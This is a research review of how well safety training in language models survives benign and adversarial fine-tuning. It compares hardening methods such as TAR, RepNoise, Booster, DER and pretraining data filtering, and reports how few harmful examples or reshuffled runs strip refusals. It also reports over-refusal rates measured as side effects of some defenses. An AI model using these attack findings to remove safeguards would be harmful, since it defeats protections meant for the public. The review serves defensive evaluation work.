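1. Copy the model and attack the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
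2. Measure how badly the safeguard has failed at points along the way.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would do less damage.

With θ for the weights, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is low when the attacked model remains as uncertain as possible about the next word of a hazardous text. For refusals, it is instead low when the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to comply. The second term keeps the model's ordinary language ability and its internal activity on ordinary text close to what they were before.

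On the same hazardous-biology questions that Che and colleagues used, the original model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. After 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models hardened with four other methods averaged between 61.3% and 66.0%. The TAR version for refusals did less well, complying with 63.9% of a set of harmful requests across five fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5% for the original model.

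Tamirisa and colleagues also tested whether the protection would last through harmless fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the biology version on economics texts for two passes. Its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. A chemistry version gained 4.2 points in economics and lost about one point on hazardous chemistry. Hardening against harmful data therefore also protected the models during this harmless fine-tuning, and they could still learn economics.

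That test was easy, though, because economics has little to do with biology and the learning rate was a tenth of the one in the biology attack that Tamirisa and colleagues examined most closely. But when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned TAR's biology model for 1,000 steps on its "retain" set, the text that TAR's training was supposed to leave unaffected, they largely restored the hazardous knowledge, much as training on hazardous text did. Che and colleagues also found that training on harmless biology papers quickly restored knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. Whether TAR's protection carries over to benign fine-tuning evidently depends on which benign data is used.

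### What happened when others repeated the tests

Even against harmful data, TAR was less robust than its developers first reported. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of their attacks failed completely and that a third recovered a score of about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times with the same code and the same released model, changing only the order of the training examples. For every attack, the best of the five runs scored above 60%, close to the model's score before hardening.

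Tamirisa and colleagues then traced part of the discrepancy to their software, which had not varied the order as they had specified. Their tests had therefore covered only orders already used during hardening. After they fixed this, the protection was consistent for 500 steps of fine-tuning but varied from run to run at 1,000.

Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in RepNoise, a method that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful questions toward random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code never shuffled those examples. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and found that, at two of the learning rates the developers had tested, the most harmful of five runs left the model about as harmful as the unhardened Llama-2-7B-Chat after an attack.

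The same hardening could be useful against accidents and nearly useless against attacks, even if benign and adversarial data affected the model in the same way. This is because an ordinary company usually fine-tunes once, while an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a hardened model loses its protection in 30% of runs. A company that fine-tunes it once has a 70% chance of keeping the protection, but an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of removing it.

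### Robustness or damage

TAR retained some resistance in Hossain and colleagues' broader tests. The released TAR model's worst-case score was about 0.76, which was 0.12 lower than Llama-3-8B-Instruct's. But before any attack, it answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Guessing would score 10%, since the questions have ten options. Part of the loss occurred because the model often wrote out an answer without giving its letter. When a language model graded the content of the answers instead, the score rose only to 24%.

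The refusal rates suggest that poor answers, which may also have lowered the small models' scores, explain only part of the TAR model's low harmfulness score. After malicious attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of requests and the original refused 10%. If their answers had been equally harmful, the extra refusals would have lowered the second judge's average from 0.76 to about 0.52. The actual average was 0.41, so refusals account for roughly two thirds of the improvement and weaker answers for the rest. This estimate combines two judges' results, and it would overstate the protection if the main judge had counted garbled answers as refusals.

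Qi and colleagues found similar damage in TAR's biology model. Its score on school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its score on a programming test from 54.7% to 21.1%. It often produced nonsense in answer to simple questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also became less safe in other respects, giving harmful answers to 18.8% of the requests in one general benchmark, up from 4.3%. Hardening is further training, so it can weaken existing refusals just as benign fine-tuning does.

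The TAR models that lost the most ability may also have resisted tampering best. Che and colleagues' best TAR model withstood tampering better than the best model from any other method, but it scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of conversation, where the original model scored 0.78. Tamirisa and colleagues' own settings show a milder trade-off. When they raised the weight on resistance, λ<sub>1</sub>, from 1 to 4, the average score on hazardous biology after attack fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, and the score on general knowledge fell from 62.5% to 54.7%.

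Yet losing capability does not by itself make a model resistant. Hossain and colleagues also applied CTRL and T-Vaccine, which reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, but the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious attacks. TAR therefore seems to provide some real protection, though few developers would accept the loss of capability that comes with it.

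Stronger protection against attackers can make a model less dependable for benign users who fine-tune it later. Tamirisa and colleagues note that when TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model's general ability is low too. They consider this acceptable, since preserving that ability is the attacker's problem. But a research company whose otherwise harmless data included some hazardous biology could ruin its own model in the same way.

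### A smaller dose of harmful data

Hossain and colleagues suspected that some methods had failed because their developers had designed them for weaker attacks. One of these is Booster, which trains a model to refuse while also making it learn less from harmful examples. Let *L*<sub>harm</sub> be the model's loss on harmful answers and *g* the direction of its gradient. Booster adds the following penalty to ordinary safety training:

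$$\lambda\,\big[\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta - \alpha g)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is how much better the model would get at producing harmful answers after one simulated step of harmful training, of size α. Keeping it small should slow an attacker. But the penalty covers only a single step from the starting weights, so it doesn't guarantee anything about what happens after hundreds of steps.

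To test whether the methods worked against a smaller amount of harmful data, the researchers limited an attack to 64 steps of 16 examples each and made only 2% of the data harmful, or about 20 examples. They searched for the most damaging version of this attack on each original model, tuned Booster and a simplified form of TAR to resist it, and then searched again for the most damaging attacks on the hardened models.

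After tuning, Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score under the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. It reduced the pretrained-only Llama-3-8B's score much less, from 0.56 to 0.41. The simplified TAR reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. These gains disappeared under the full attack with LoRA, where every model hardened with either method scored at least 0.82.

On the curve used for CRL, a single sensitivity could explain even this sharp a contrast. Booster's result for Qwen3-8B under the weakened attack implies that it cut the model's sensitivity to about a twelfth. For the hardened model to reach 0.82, the full attack would have to deliver about 30 times the dose of the weakened one. That is easily possible, because the full attack uses only harmful data and can run for 1,024 steps, showing the model up to 800 times as many harmful examples as the weakened attack, counting repeats.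 A large reduction in sensitivity can therefore barely change a worst-case score.

This supports the dose explanation but doesn't establish that benign and adversarial robustness are the same property. The weakened attack still contained harmful examples, so it is more like a slightly contaminated customer dataset than ordinary training. Protection against 20 harmful examples among 1,000 harmless ones may not extend to data that weakens refusals even though it contains nothing harmful.

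The test does support a narrower claim about hardening, which Qi and colleagues compare to the TL-15 rating for safes. That rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B would justify a similarly limited claim for slightly contaminated data, but not for open attack.

### Protection applied during fine-tuning

A company that sells fine-tuning controls the training, so it can do more than harden the starting model. Alssum and colleagues treated the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old ability as it learns a new task, and applied existing methods for preventing it. They safety-trained a pretrained-only Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples. Then they fine-tuned it on mathematics, classifying film reviews or programming, first with clean data and then with data that was 10% harmful.

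One of the methods, A-GEM, keeps some safety examples in memory and uses them to check each update. Let *g* be the gradient from the customer's data and *g*<sub>s</sub> the gradient from the stored examples. If the two point in conflicting directions, meaning that *g*·*g*<sub>s</sub> is negative, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s$$

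A-GEM worked well on clean data but less well on contaminated data. After clean mathematics training, the model gave unsafe answers to 0.9% of harmful requests, compared with 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. With 10% harmful examples in the data, the figures were 16.6% and 76.7%. A-GEM's unsafe-answer rate also rose from 1.6% to 15.0% for film reviews and from 0.4% to 6.8% for programming. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between harmful examples and safety training, which earlier work found difficult for methods that adjust gradients.

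Dark Experience Replay, or DER, also stores safety examples, along with the safety-trained model's raw output scores for them. While the model trains on the customer's data, DER penalizes any departure from those scores:

$$L = L_{\text{customer}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, z)}\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

Here *x* is a stored request, *z* the stored scores and *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) the current model's scores. A third method, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), stores no safety examples. It is meant to keep the model's final internal activity on the customer's data close to the safety-trained model's. Alssum and colleagues compared both with Lisa, an existing defense that also uses safety data during fine-tuning. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers after mathematics training.

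| Method | Clean data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |

DER and Lisa protected the model from both clean and contaminated data. LwF also seemed to until the harmful share reached 20%, when its protection collapsed, so a test that stopped at 10% would have missed the failure. Results on clean data did not reliably predict how the methods ranked on contaminated data. A-GEM looked safer than LwF on clean data but much less safe when 10% of the data was harmful.

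DER succeeds partly because it reinforces refusal throughout training, which hardening before release cannot do, but this has side effects. After training on mathematics data containing 10% harmful examples, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. When the mathematics data was clean, DER also lowered accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%.

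These results are good evidence that one method can protect against both accidental damage and contaminated data when the provider runs the training. But this protection, like the constrained objective that Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed, does not help once the weights are public.

### Removing hazardous text from pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning hazardous biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and some on filtered versions. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models showed no clear loss of ability outside biology.

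The researchers used the same procedure for benign and adversarial fine-tuning and changed only the data. The adversarial runs trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and the benign runs used Wikipedia articles. The filtered models resisted the adversarial training far better than models with protection added after pretraining, and benign training did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Filtering is the most convincing case of one intervention that improves both kinds of robustness.

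They gave the same benign training to an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues call representation rerouting. Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text but leaves its earlier learning largely recoverable. The protection failed quickly when the model was trained on the Wikipedia articles. This also suggests that Che and colleagues' benign test, which used far less of the same kind of text, was too mild.

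The difference between filtering and circuit breaking suggests why both kinds of robustness improved together. Training on even unrelated data can disturb the suppression of knowledge that a model still has. If the model never learned the knowledge, training on Wikipedia articles can't bring it back, and an attacker has to teach it from scratch, which takes suitable data as well as computing time. The collection of hazardous biology papers used in these attacks and the related tests cost more than $200,000 to build, according to the researchers who built them.

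O'Brien and colleagues also made the knowledge test harder to pass by guesswork. On the standard version, a model that always chooses the longest answer scores 46%. A rise from 25% to the mid-forties after an attack, such as the one in TAR's original results, could therefore come partly from the model learning to exploit the format. The scores above 60% that Qi and colleagues obtained are harder to explain that way.

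The benign fine-tuning test of filtered models used only general text, but a company might train on ordinary biology. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on hazardous papers, and ordinary biology would probably weaken their defenses less, but the researchers did not test it. Filtered models can still use hazardous information included in the prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with such prompts.

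The success with biology may not extend to refusals either. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works better for biology because detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no specialized knowledge to be toxic or to attempt a harmful request.

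## Which measurable properties have been tested against both?

Researchers have proposed several predictors of robustness, but they have usually tested each one against only benign or only adversarial fine-tuning data. The main exception is a study of how closely a model's safety-training data resembles its later fine-tuning data.

### Similarity between the safety data and the later data

Companies seldom publish their safety data, so Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built their own starting models. They trained pretrained-only models on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples, which paired harmful requests with the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They had 7,774 safety examples to choose from. For each later dataset *T*, they scored every safety example *z*′ by its average similarity to that dataset:

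$$\text{sim}(z', T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z \in T} \cos\big(f(z), f(z')\big)$$

Here *f*(*z*) is the internal activity at the end of example *z* in a chat model without safety training. They then trained one starting model on the 5,000 most similar safety examples, one on the 5,000 least similar and one on a random 5,000. For most models they repeated this with 1,000 examples.

Two of the later datasets, Alpaca and SAMSum (16,000 chat summaries), were benign. The third contained the 100 openly harmful examples from the 2023 experiments, and the fourth contained 100 harmless requests for lists, such as tips for staying healthy. Hsiung and colleagues class the fourth as harmful because Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 56% of requests after training on it, compared with 75% after training on the openly harmful data. This report also counts training on the lists as adversarial, because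 they chose these examples to weaken safety.

The table gives the share of harmful answers for the versions with 5,000 safety examples. In each cell, the first figure is for the high-similarity version and the second for the low-similarity one.

| Model | Before later fine-tuning | After openly harmful data | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.0% / 6.7% | 67.0% / 69.7% | 44.7% / 39.7% | 39.0% / 35.7% |
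| Llama-2-13B | 16.7% / 10.3% | 80.7% / 76.3% | 52.8% / 48.7% | 80.3% / 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.3% / 23.3% | 82.7% / 75.0% | 76.0% / 68.0% | 81.7% / 76.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.7% / 10.3% | 89.0% / 85.3% | 65.7% / 62.3% | 64.7% / 58.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.5% / 12.3% | 74.3% / 67.3% | 72.7% / 70.3% | 53.7% / 49.3% |

Counting the versions with 1,000 safety examples, the low-similarity model was safer in all 18 benign comparisons, all nine with the list data, and eight of the nine with openly harmful data. The exception, Llama-2-7B after openly harmful training, is probably noise. When Hsiung and colleagues repeated that run with a few safety examples mixed into the harmful data, the low-similarity model was safer, at 40.7% compared with 46.7%.

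The average advantage was 4.9 percentage points after fine-tuning on openly harmful data, 5.0 after Alpaca and 7.5 after SAMSum. The largest advantage was 20 points, for Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 safety examples after fine-tuning on SAMSum. The table above may understate the effect, because two sets of 5,000 drawn from the same 7,774 examples must share at least 2,226.

However, much of this advantage existed before the later fine-tuning. Averaged over all models and datasets, the low-similarity versions ended 5.8 points safer, but they had started 3.9 points safer. If robustness is measured by the rise in harmful answers, the advantage shrinks to about 2 points, and in three of the nine settings harmful answers rose more in the low-similarity versions. Subtracting the starting score slightly understates the advantage, since a model that starts out more harmful has less room to get worse. Llama-2-7B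 gives the cleanest comparison because its versions began within half a point of each other. Its low-similarity versions ended an average of 2 to 3 points safer.

Similarity also made little difference under attack compared with the rise in harmful answers. In the Llama-2-7B versions with 1,000 safety examples, five weight updates on openly harmful data raised the share of harmful answers from about 21% to 70% in the low-similarity version and 73% in the high-similarity version.

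Similarity is still the best candidate for a shared predictor, because lower similarity between the safety data and the later fine-tuning data went with greater robustness for both benign and harmful data in five models. But similarity depends on the later task as well as the model. Hsiung and colleagues built a separate starting model for each later dataset. They fine-tuned the version whose safety data least resembled chat summaries on the chat summaries, and a different version on the harmful examples. No experiment shows that a model with low similarity to a company's task also withstands an attack.

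It might not, because an attacker chooses *T*, so worst-case robustness depends on the highest similarity that any attack dataset can reach. Someone who knows the safety data can write training examples that closely resemble it, whatever data the developer selected. Hsiung and colleagues make a related point when they advise developers to keep safety data private. Their main proposal is that companies selling fine-tuning compare a customer's data with the safety data of several models and offer the model whose safety data is least similar. The calculation takes 5 to 10 minutes on one graphics processor. A person who downloads a model usually can't make this comparison, because the safety data isn't public.

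### The amount of safety data

The same experiments also allow a comparison by number of safety examples, which doesn't depend on the later task. Using all 7,774 examples instead of a random 1,000 made a larger difference than similarity did, at least for benign data.

| Model | After openly harmful data, 1,000 → all | After Alpaca, 1,000 → all | After SAMSum, 1,000 → all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 76.3% → 64.0% | 56.3% → 32.3% | 48.7% → 29.7% |
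| Llama-2-13B | 84.0% → 73.3% | 59.3% → 38.0% | 80.0% → 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.3% → 86.3% | 69.7% → 65.7% | 84.0% → 71.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% → 89.7% | 81.3% → 63.0% | 59.0% → 52.3% |

More safety data helped every model on both benign datasets. Under attack, it helped only the two Llama models, and Gemma-2-9B became far worse. That result is strange because the model reached 86.3% after the same attack with no safety data. It needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. Even setting that result aside, the two Gemma models give no evidence that a property that predicts benign robustness also predicts adversarial robustness.

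*LoX* (2025) also found that models trained on more safety data lost less safety when later trained on school mathematics. It proposes a finer measure that compares how prominent the safety-related part of the weights is before and after fine-tuning. This measure requires the fine-tuned model, so it can help explain a loss of safety but cannot predict one before release.

The amount of safety data is a rough guide to robustness, since Guo and colleagues' extra safety training improved robustness little. The content of the safety examples may matter as much as their number.

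### How natural the refusals are

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that stock refusals are easy to learn and equally easy to overwrite. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to a set of harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". When they trained a model to refuse every harmful request with the same sentence, it learned to do so within about 100 steps, as quickly as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. Explaining what is wrong with a particular request draws more on what the model already knows about language.

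Their measure is perplexity. They take a safety-trained model's answer *r* to a harmful request *x* and ask how surprising it is to the pretrained-only model, *p*<sub>pre</sub>:

$$\text{PPL}(r \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t} \log p_{\text{pre}}(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 3 means the pretrained-only model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means a more natural answer.

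Zhang and colleagues trained nine versions each of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests, varying the safety answers between versions. They then fine-tuned every version on 10,000 examples from Alpaca. Within each model, versions with lower perplexity tended to show a smaller increase in harmfulness, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. When they pooled the three models, the correlation fell to 0.28, so perplexity accounted for only about 8% of the variation. A developer could use perplexity to choose between ways of training one model, but it would be of little use for comparing different models.

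The results for Llama-3-8B include clear exceptions. Some versions learned to give the safe answer only after a sentence of the model's ordinary output, and others learned to recover after a harmful opening.

| Safety answers used in training | Perplexity | Harmful answers before → after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Natural explanations | 3.6 | 35.1% → 60.6% |
| Natural explanations after an ordinary sentence | 3.2 | 66.0% → 81.4% |
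| An existing chat model's own answers | 6.5 | 37.7% → 68.7% |
| Stock refusals | 38.4 | 41.9% → 79.8% |
| Stock refusals with recovery examples | 3.6 | 77.4% → 82.0% |

The second version had less than a tenth of the perplexity of stock refusals but ended up slightly more harmful. It supports the measure only in that its harmfulness rose by 15 points instead of 38, and it had less room to rise because it started out more harmful. Zhang and colleagues also caution that lowering perplexity below about 3 brought little further benefit.

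A smaller experiment offers better evidence that naturalness itself matters. For each request, the researchers drew 50 answers from Alpaca-7B, kept the safe ones, and trained the model to prefer one of them. They changed only the rule for picking the preferred answer. Picking the most natural safe answer instead of the least natural led to more harmful answers before benign fine-tuning (14.8% versus 12.9%) but fewer afterward (58.6% versus 65.8%).

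The benefit extended to mathematics. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with natural explanations.

Zhang and colleagues did not test adversarial fine-tuning. They tested two kinds of prompt-based attack, which leave the weights unchanged, and the models with more natural answers were less harmful under both. Harmful training data directly trains models against refusals of any style, so natural refusals might last no longer than stock ones. Fine-tuning the existing versions on a few dozen harmful examples would answer this question with little compute.

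### Whether the model separates harmful from harmless requests

A model has to recognize a harmful request before it can refuse it, so how clearly it separates harmful from harmless requests internally seems a natural property to measure. *DataShield* and Lee and colleagues found that this separability survives both benign and adversarial fine-tuning.

This durability makes separability hard to use as a predictor, because a useful predictor has to differ between robust and fragile models, and separability is high nearly everywhere, even in pretrained-only models. Some of it isn't specific to language models, since a simple classifier that only counted the words in each request reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on the requests in Lee and colleagues' tests.

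Separability predicted little about robustness to benign fine-tuning in Zhang and colleagues' models. Probes told harmful from harmless requests with about 99.7% accuracy in the pretrained-only Llama-3-8B, the version with stock refusals and the version with natural explanations. Yet after mathematics training, the version with natural explanations refused harmful requests twice as often as the version with stock refusals. The probes' task was easy, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets and probably differed in style. For adversarial fine-tuning, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* that models with the same refusal behavior and the same probe scores can differ in how fast harmful training breaks them. Some broke within 5 weight updates and others after 10 to 25.

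Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, developed a more elaborate score from the same kind of internal activity. At each layer ℓ of a model with *L* layers, they look for the direction *v*<sub>ℓ</sub> in which activity varies much more in the safety-trained model than in its pretrained-only version. They measure how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along it, *d*<sub>ℓ</sub>, and compare it with the refusal direction *r*<sub>ℓ</sub>, the difference between the model's average activity on the two kinds of request:

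$$\text{fragility} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\big(1 - |\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\big)$$

A model gets a high fragility score if the distinction is strong in its later layers but lies away from the refusal direction. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, five of which were initially safe, with LoRA on up to 200 harmless Alpaca examples. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest fragility score of those five. After 200 examples, it complied with 68% of harmful requests on average, while the other four complied with all of them.

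This is weak evidence, because a score with no predictive value would have had a one-in-five chance of picking out the only model of the five that held up. That model, Gemma-2-9B, did reach full compliance at some smaller amounts of data. The other four tied at maximum compliance, so the test could not rank them. *Skin-Deep* did not include adversarial fine-tuning, and it presents the score as a complement to behavioral tests rather than a way to predict robustness across attacks.

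Four of the models given a fragility score also appear in Lee and colleagues' attack experiments, which used 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples. Some researchers worked on both studies. Comparing the two sets of published results gives a rough test of whether the fragility score also predicts how vulnerable models are to attacks.

| Model | Fragility score | Refusals before attack | Fewest harmful examples that cut refusals to 20% or less |
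|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.96 | 91% to 93% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.60 | 92% to 96% | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.90 | 97% to 99% | 10, in two of three runs |
| Tulu-3-8B | 2.29 | 99% to 100% | 25 |

The models at the top of the table failed first under attack, although they should have lasted longest if the score predicted robustness to attack. With four models, two of them tied, an ordering this consistent would arise by chance about one time in 12, so the result does not show that the score generally ranks models in reverse under attack. It is still a reason not to assume that a score that looks promising on benign data will rank models correctly under attack.

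### The safe region around the weights

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* turned its tests of random weight changes into a predictor that needs no fine-tuning data at all. Let *S*(θ) be the percentage of harmful requests that a model with weights θ does not refuse, and let *d* be a random direction, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer. The score, called VISAGE, is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\,100 - S(\theta + \alpha d)\,\big], \qquad \alpha \text{ uniform between } -0.5 \text{ and } 0.5$$

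averaged over three directions. Higher is safer. The average leaves out points where the model refuses nothing, so VISAGE mostly measures how safe the model is inside the region, not how wide the region is. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* describes it as an average depth and leaves a measure of width to later work.

The study tested the forecast only on harmful data and only on two models. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama complied with 85.2% of harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. The model with the higher score complied less often both times, but with two models, chance alone would produce the correct order half the time. The 12-point difference in score corresponded to a difference of only 1 to 4 points in compliance after fine-tuning.

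The score depends on more than the weights. In a separate comparison in the same study, Vicuna scored 77.4 instead of 73.3. Changing the background instructions had a much larger effect. One Mistral model scored 74.1 with its usual instructions, 20.8 with none, and 85.7 with Llama 2's. Anyone who downloads a model can change those instructions, so a developer would need to report the lowest score rather than the usual one.

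Nobody seems to have tested VISAGE against benign fine-tuning, although the random weight changes it uses resemble a harmless update more than an attack. Chen and colleagues measured the safety basin more directly and suggested that the Mistral model with the narrow basin might lose its safety more easily on new datasets. But they traced the effects of fine-tuning only in Qwen2.5-7B, so that prediction is also untested.

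Yang and colleagues found that the width of the safe region depends heavily on the direction, and they saw a similarly narrow region in Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A single width averaged over random directions would obscure the short distances that an attacker would use. Measuring the steepest direction does not solve this problem, because Guo and colleagues' Fisher sensitivities predicted robustness poorly.

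### Safety before fine-tuning

The easiest predictor to obtain is the refusal rate, which every developer already measures. It predicted robustness to adversarial fine-tuning rather well in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The two models that refused least often, Yi-1.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, lost most of their refusals after five harmful examples. OLMo-2-7B refused at least 99% of harmful requests at the start and, like Tulu-3-8B, did not lose most of its refusals until 25 examples. OLMo-2-13B fits less well, because it had an equally high starting rate but lost most of its refusals after ten examples in one set of runs, though not in another.

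Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B started from the same pretrained-only model, so their later training must explain why one model's refusals collapsed after 5 examples and the other's after 25. After 100 examples, all six models refused almost nothing, so a worst-case score would show no benefit from the higher starting refusal rate.

For benign fine-tuning, the answer depends on whether robustness means a low final level of harm or a small rise. Zhang and colleagues trained nine versions of each model. Versions that gave fewer harmful answers before fine-tuning on Alpaca also tended to give fewer afterward, with correlations of 0.65 for Mistral, 0.75 for Qwen and 0.82 for Llama, calculated here from their published results. But the share of harmful answers also tended to rise more in these safer versions, because versions that were already harmful had less room to get worse. The correlations between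 the starting share and the rise were −0.56, −0.87 and −0.88, respectively. Ranking the versions by the smallest rise would therefore often favor the ones that started out least safe.

Even the final rate of harmful answers is hard to predict across different models. After another type of safety training, Zhang and colleagues' Mistral model gave harmful answers to 0.06% of requests, and their Vicuna model did so for 7.6%. Benign fine-tuning raised these rates to 75.4% and 48.5%, so Mistral ended up much less safe than Vicuna despite starting out safer.

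Most released chat models also have starting compliance rates on standard tests that are too similar to tell the models apart. The four in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* complied with between 0.2% and 2.5% of harmful requests. Whether a model has had safety training predicts its score after an attack no better, since post-training had opposite effects in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

The table sets out what researchers have tested for each property. "Not tested" marks an empty cell.

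| Property | Forecast under benign fine-tuning | Forecast under adversarial fine-tuning | Both in one study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low similarity of safety data to later data | Safer in 18 of 18 comparisons | Safer in 8 of 9 with openly harmful data and 9 of 9 with harmless lists | Yes, but with a different starting model for each dataset |
| More safety data | Safer in 8 of 8 comparisons | Safer in two Llama models, no gain in two Gemma models | Yes |
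| Natural refusals | Smaller rise in harm, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within a model and 0.28 across models | Not tested | No |
| Separability of requests | Equal scores, different outcomes | Equal scores, different outcomes | No |
| *Skin-Deep* fragility score | Picked out the one survivor among five models | Not tested directly; reversed order in four models across two studies | No |
| VISAGE | Not tested | Correct order for two models | No |
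| Refusal rate before fine-tuning | Higher rate went with less final harm but a larger rise within a model; unreliable across models | Higher rate mostly went with slower collapse in six models, but not with a better final result | No |

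## What a single robustness score can and cannot tell

None of the proposed predictors can replace actual fine-tuning tests, so anyone choosing a model has to rely on published test scores, often a single number per model. Whether that number can describe robustness to both benign and adversarial fine-tuning depends on which kinds of fine-tuning the testers tried and how they summarized the results.

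### A guarantee in one direction

Suppose testers fine-tune a model *M* in many ways, some benign and some adversarial. They score every result with the same judge and the same harmful requests, then publish the highest score among the results that stay within the utility limit. Call this published score *Â*(*M*), and let *M*<sub>*t*</sub> be the result of any benign run that they tried and that stayed within the limit. Then

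$$H(M_t) \le \hat{A}(M) \le A(M)$$

where *A*(*M*) is the true worst case. If the published score is 0.20, none of those benign runs scored above 0.20. If it is 0.88, the benign results could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88.

We can learn almost nothing about attacks from a good benign score, since a result of 0.05 only shows that the worst case is at least 0.05. A bad score is more informative, because if fine-tuning on harmless data alone brings a model to 0.60, an attacker can reach at least 0.60 without collecting any harmful examples.

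In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues include benign runs in each model's worst-case score, so no benign run can score above it. But every worst-case score was above 0.74, too high for this limit to be useful. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, had a worst-case score of 0.88 but a benign average of only 0.35. The worst-case scores also don't show CRL's improvement on benign data. Larger models' scores seem too high to be useful as limits too. In preliminary tests with 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

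The benchmark's other summary, the malicious average, leaves out the benign runs. Even a low malicious average would therefore guarantee nothing about benign fine-tuning.

### What the search leaves out

A low worst-case score would cover only the data and settings that the testers tried. TamperBench's benign data consists of passages from books, so its score would not cover a company's training on customer-service conversations. Resistance to strong attacks would still be encouraging, because harmful data usually does more damage than ordinary data, but it would not guarantee that the model withstands that training.

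A search can also miss the worst settings. If 2% of the possible settings produced a much more harmful model, 40 random tries would miss all of them 45% of the time. Hossain and colleagues' search uses earlier results to choose later settings, which should reduce this risk. The score also depends on the amount of data. When Hossain and colleagues gave an attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64, the best scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

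*A Few Steps Further* (2026) applies a check from older research on adversarial attacks. The evaluator plots an attack's success against the number of steps and confirms that doubling the steps does not increase it. According to the older research, few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Hardening methods have often failed this kind of check. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have found that the best methods last only several hundred, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite.

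### Averages, maximums and lost ability

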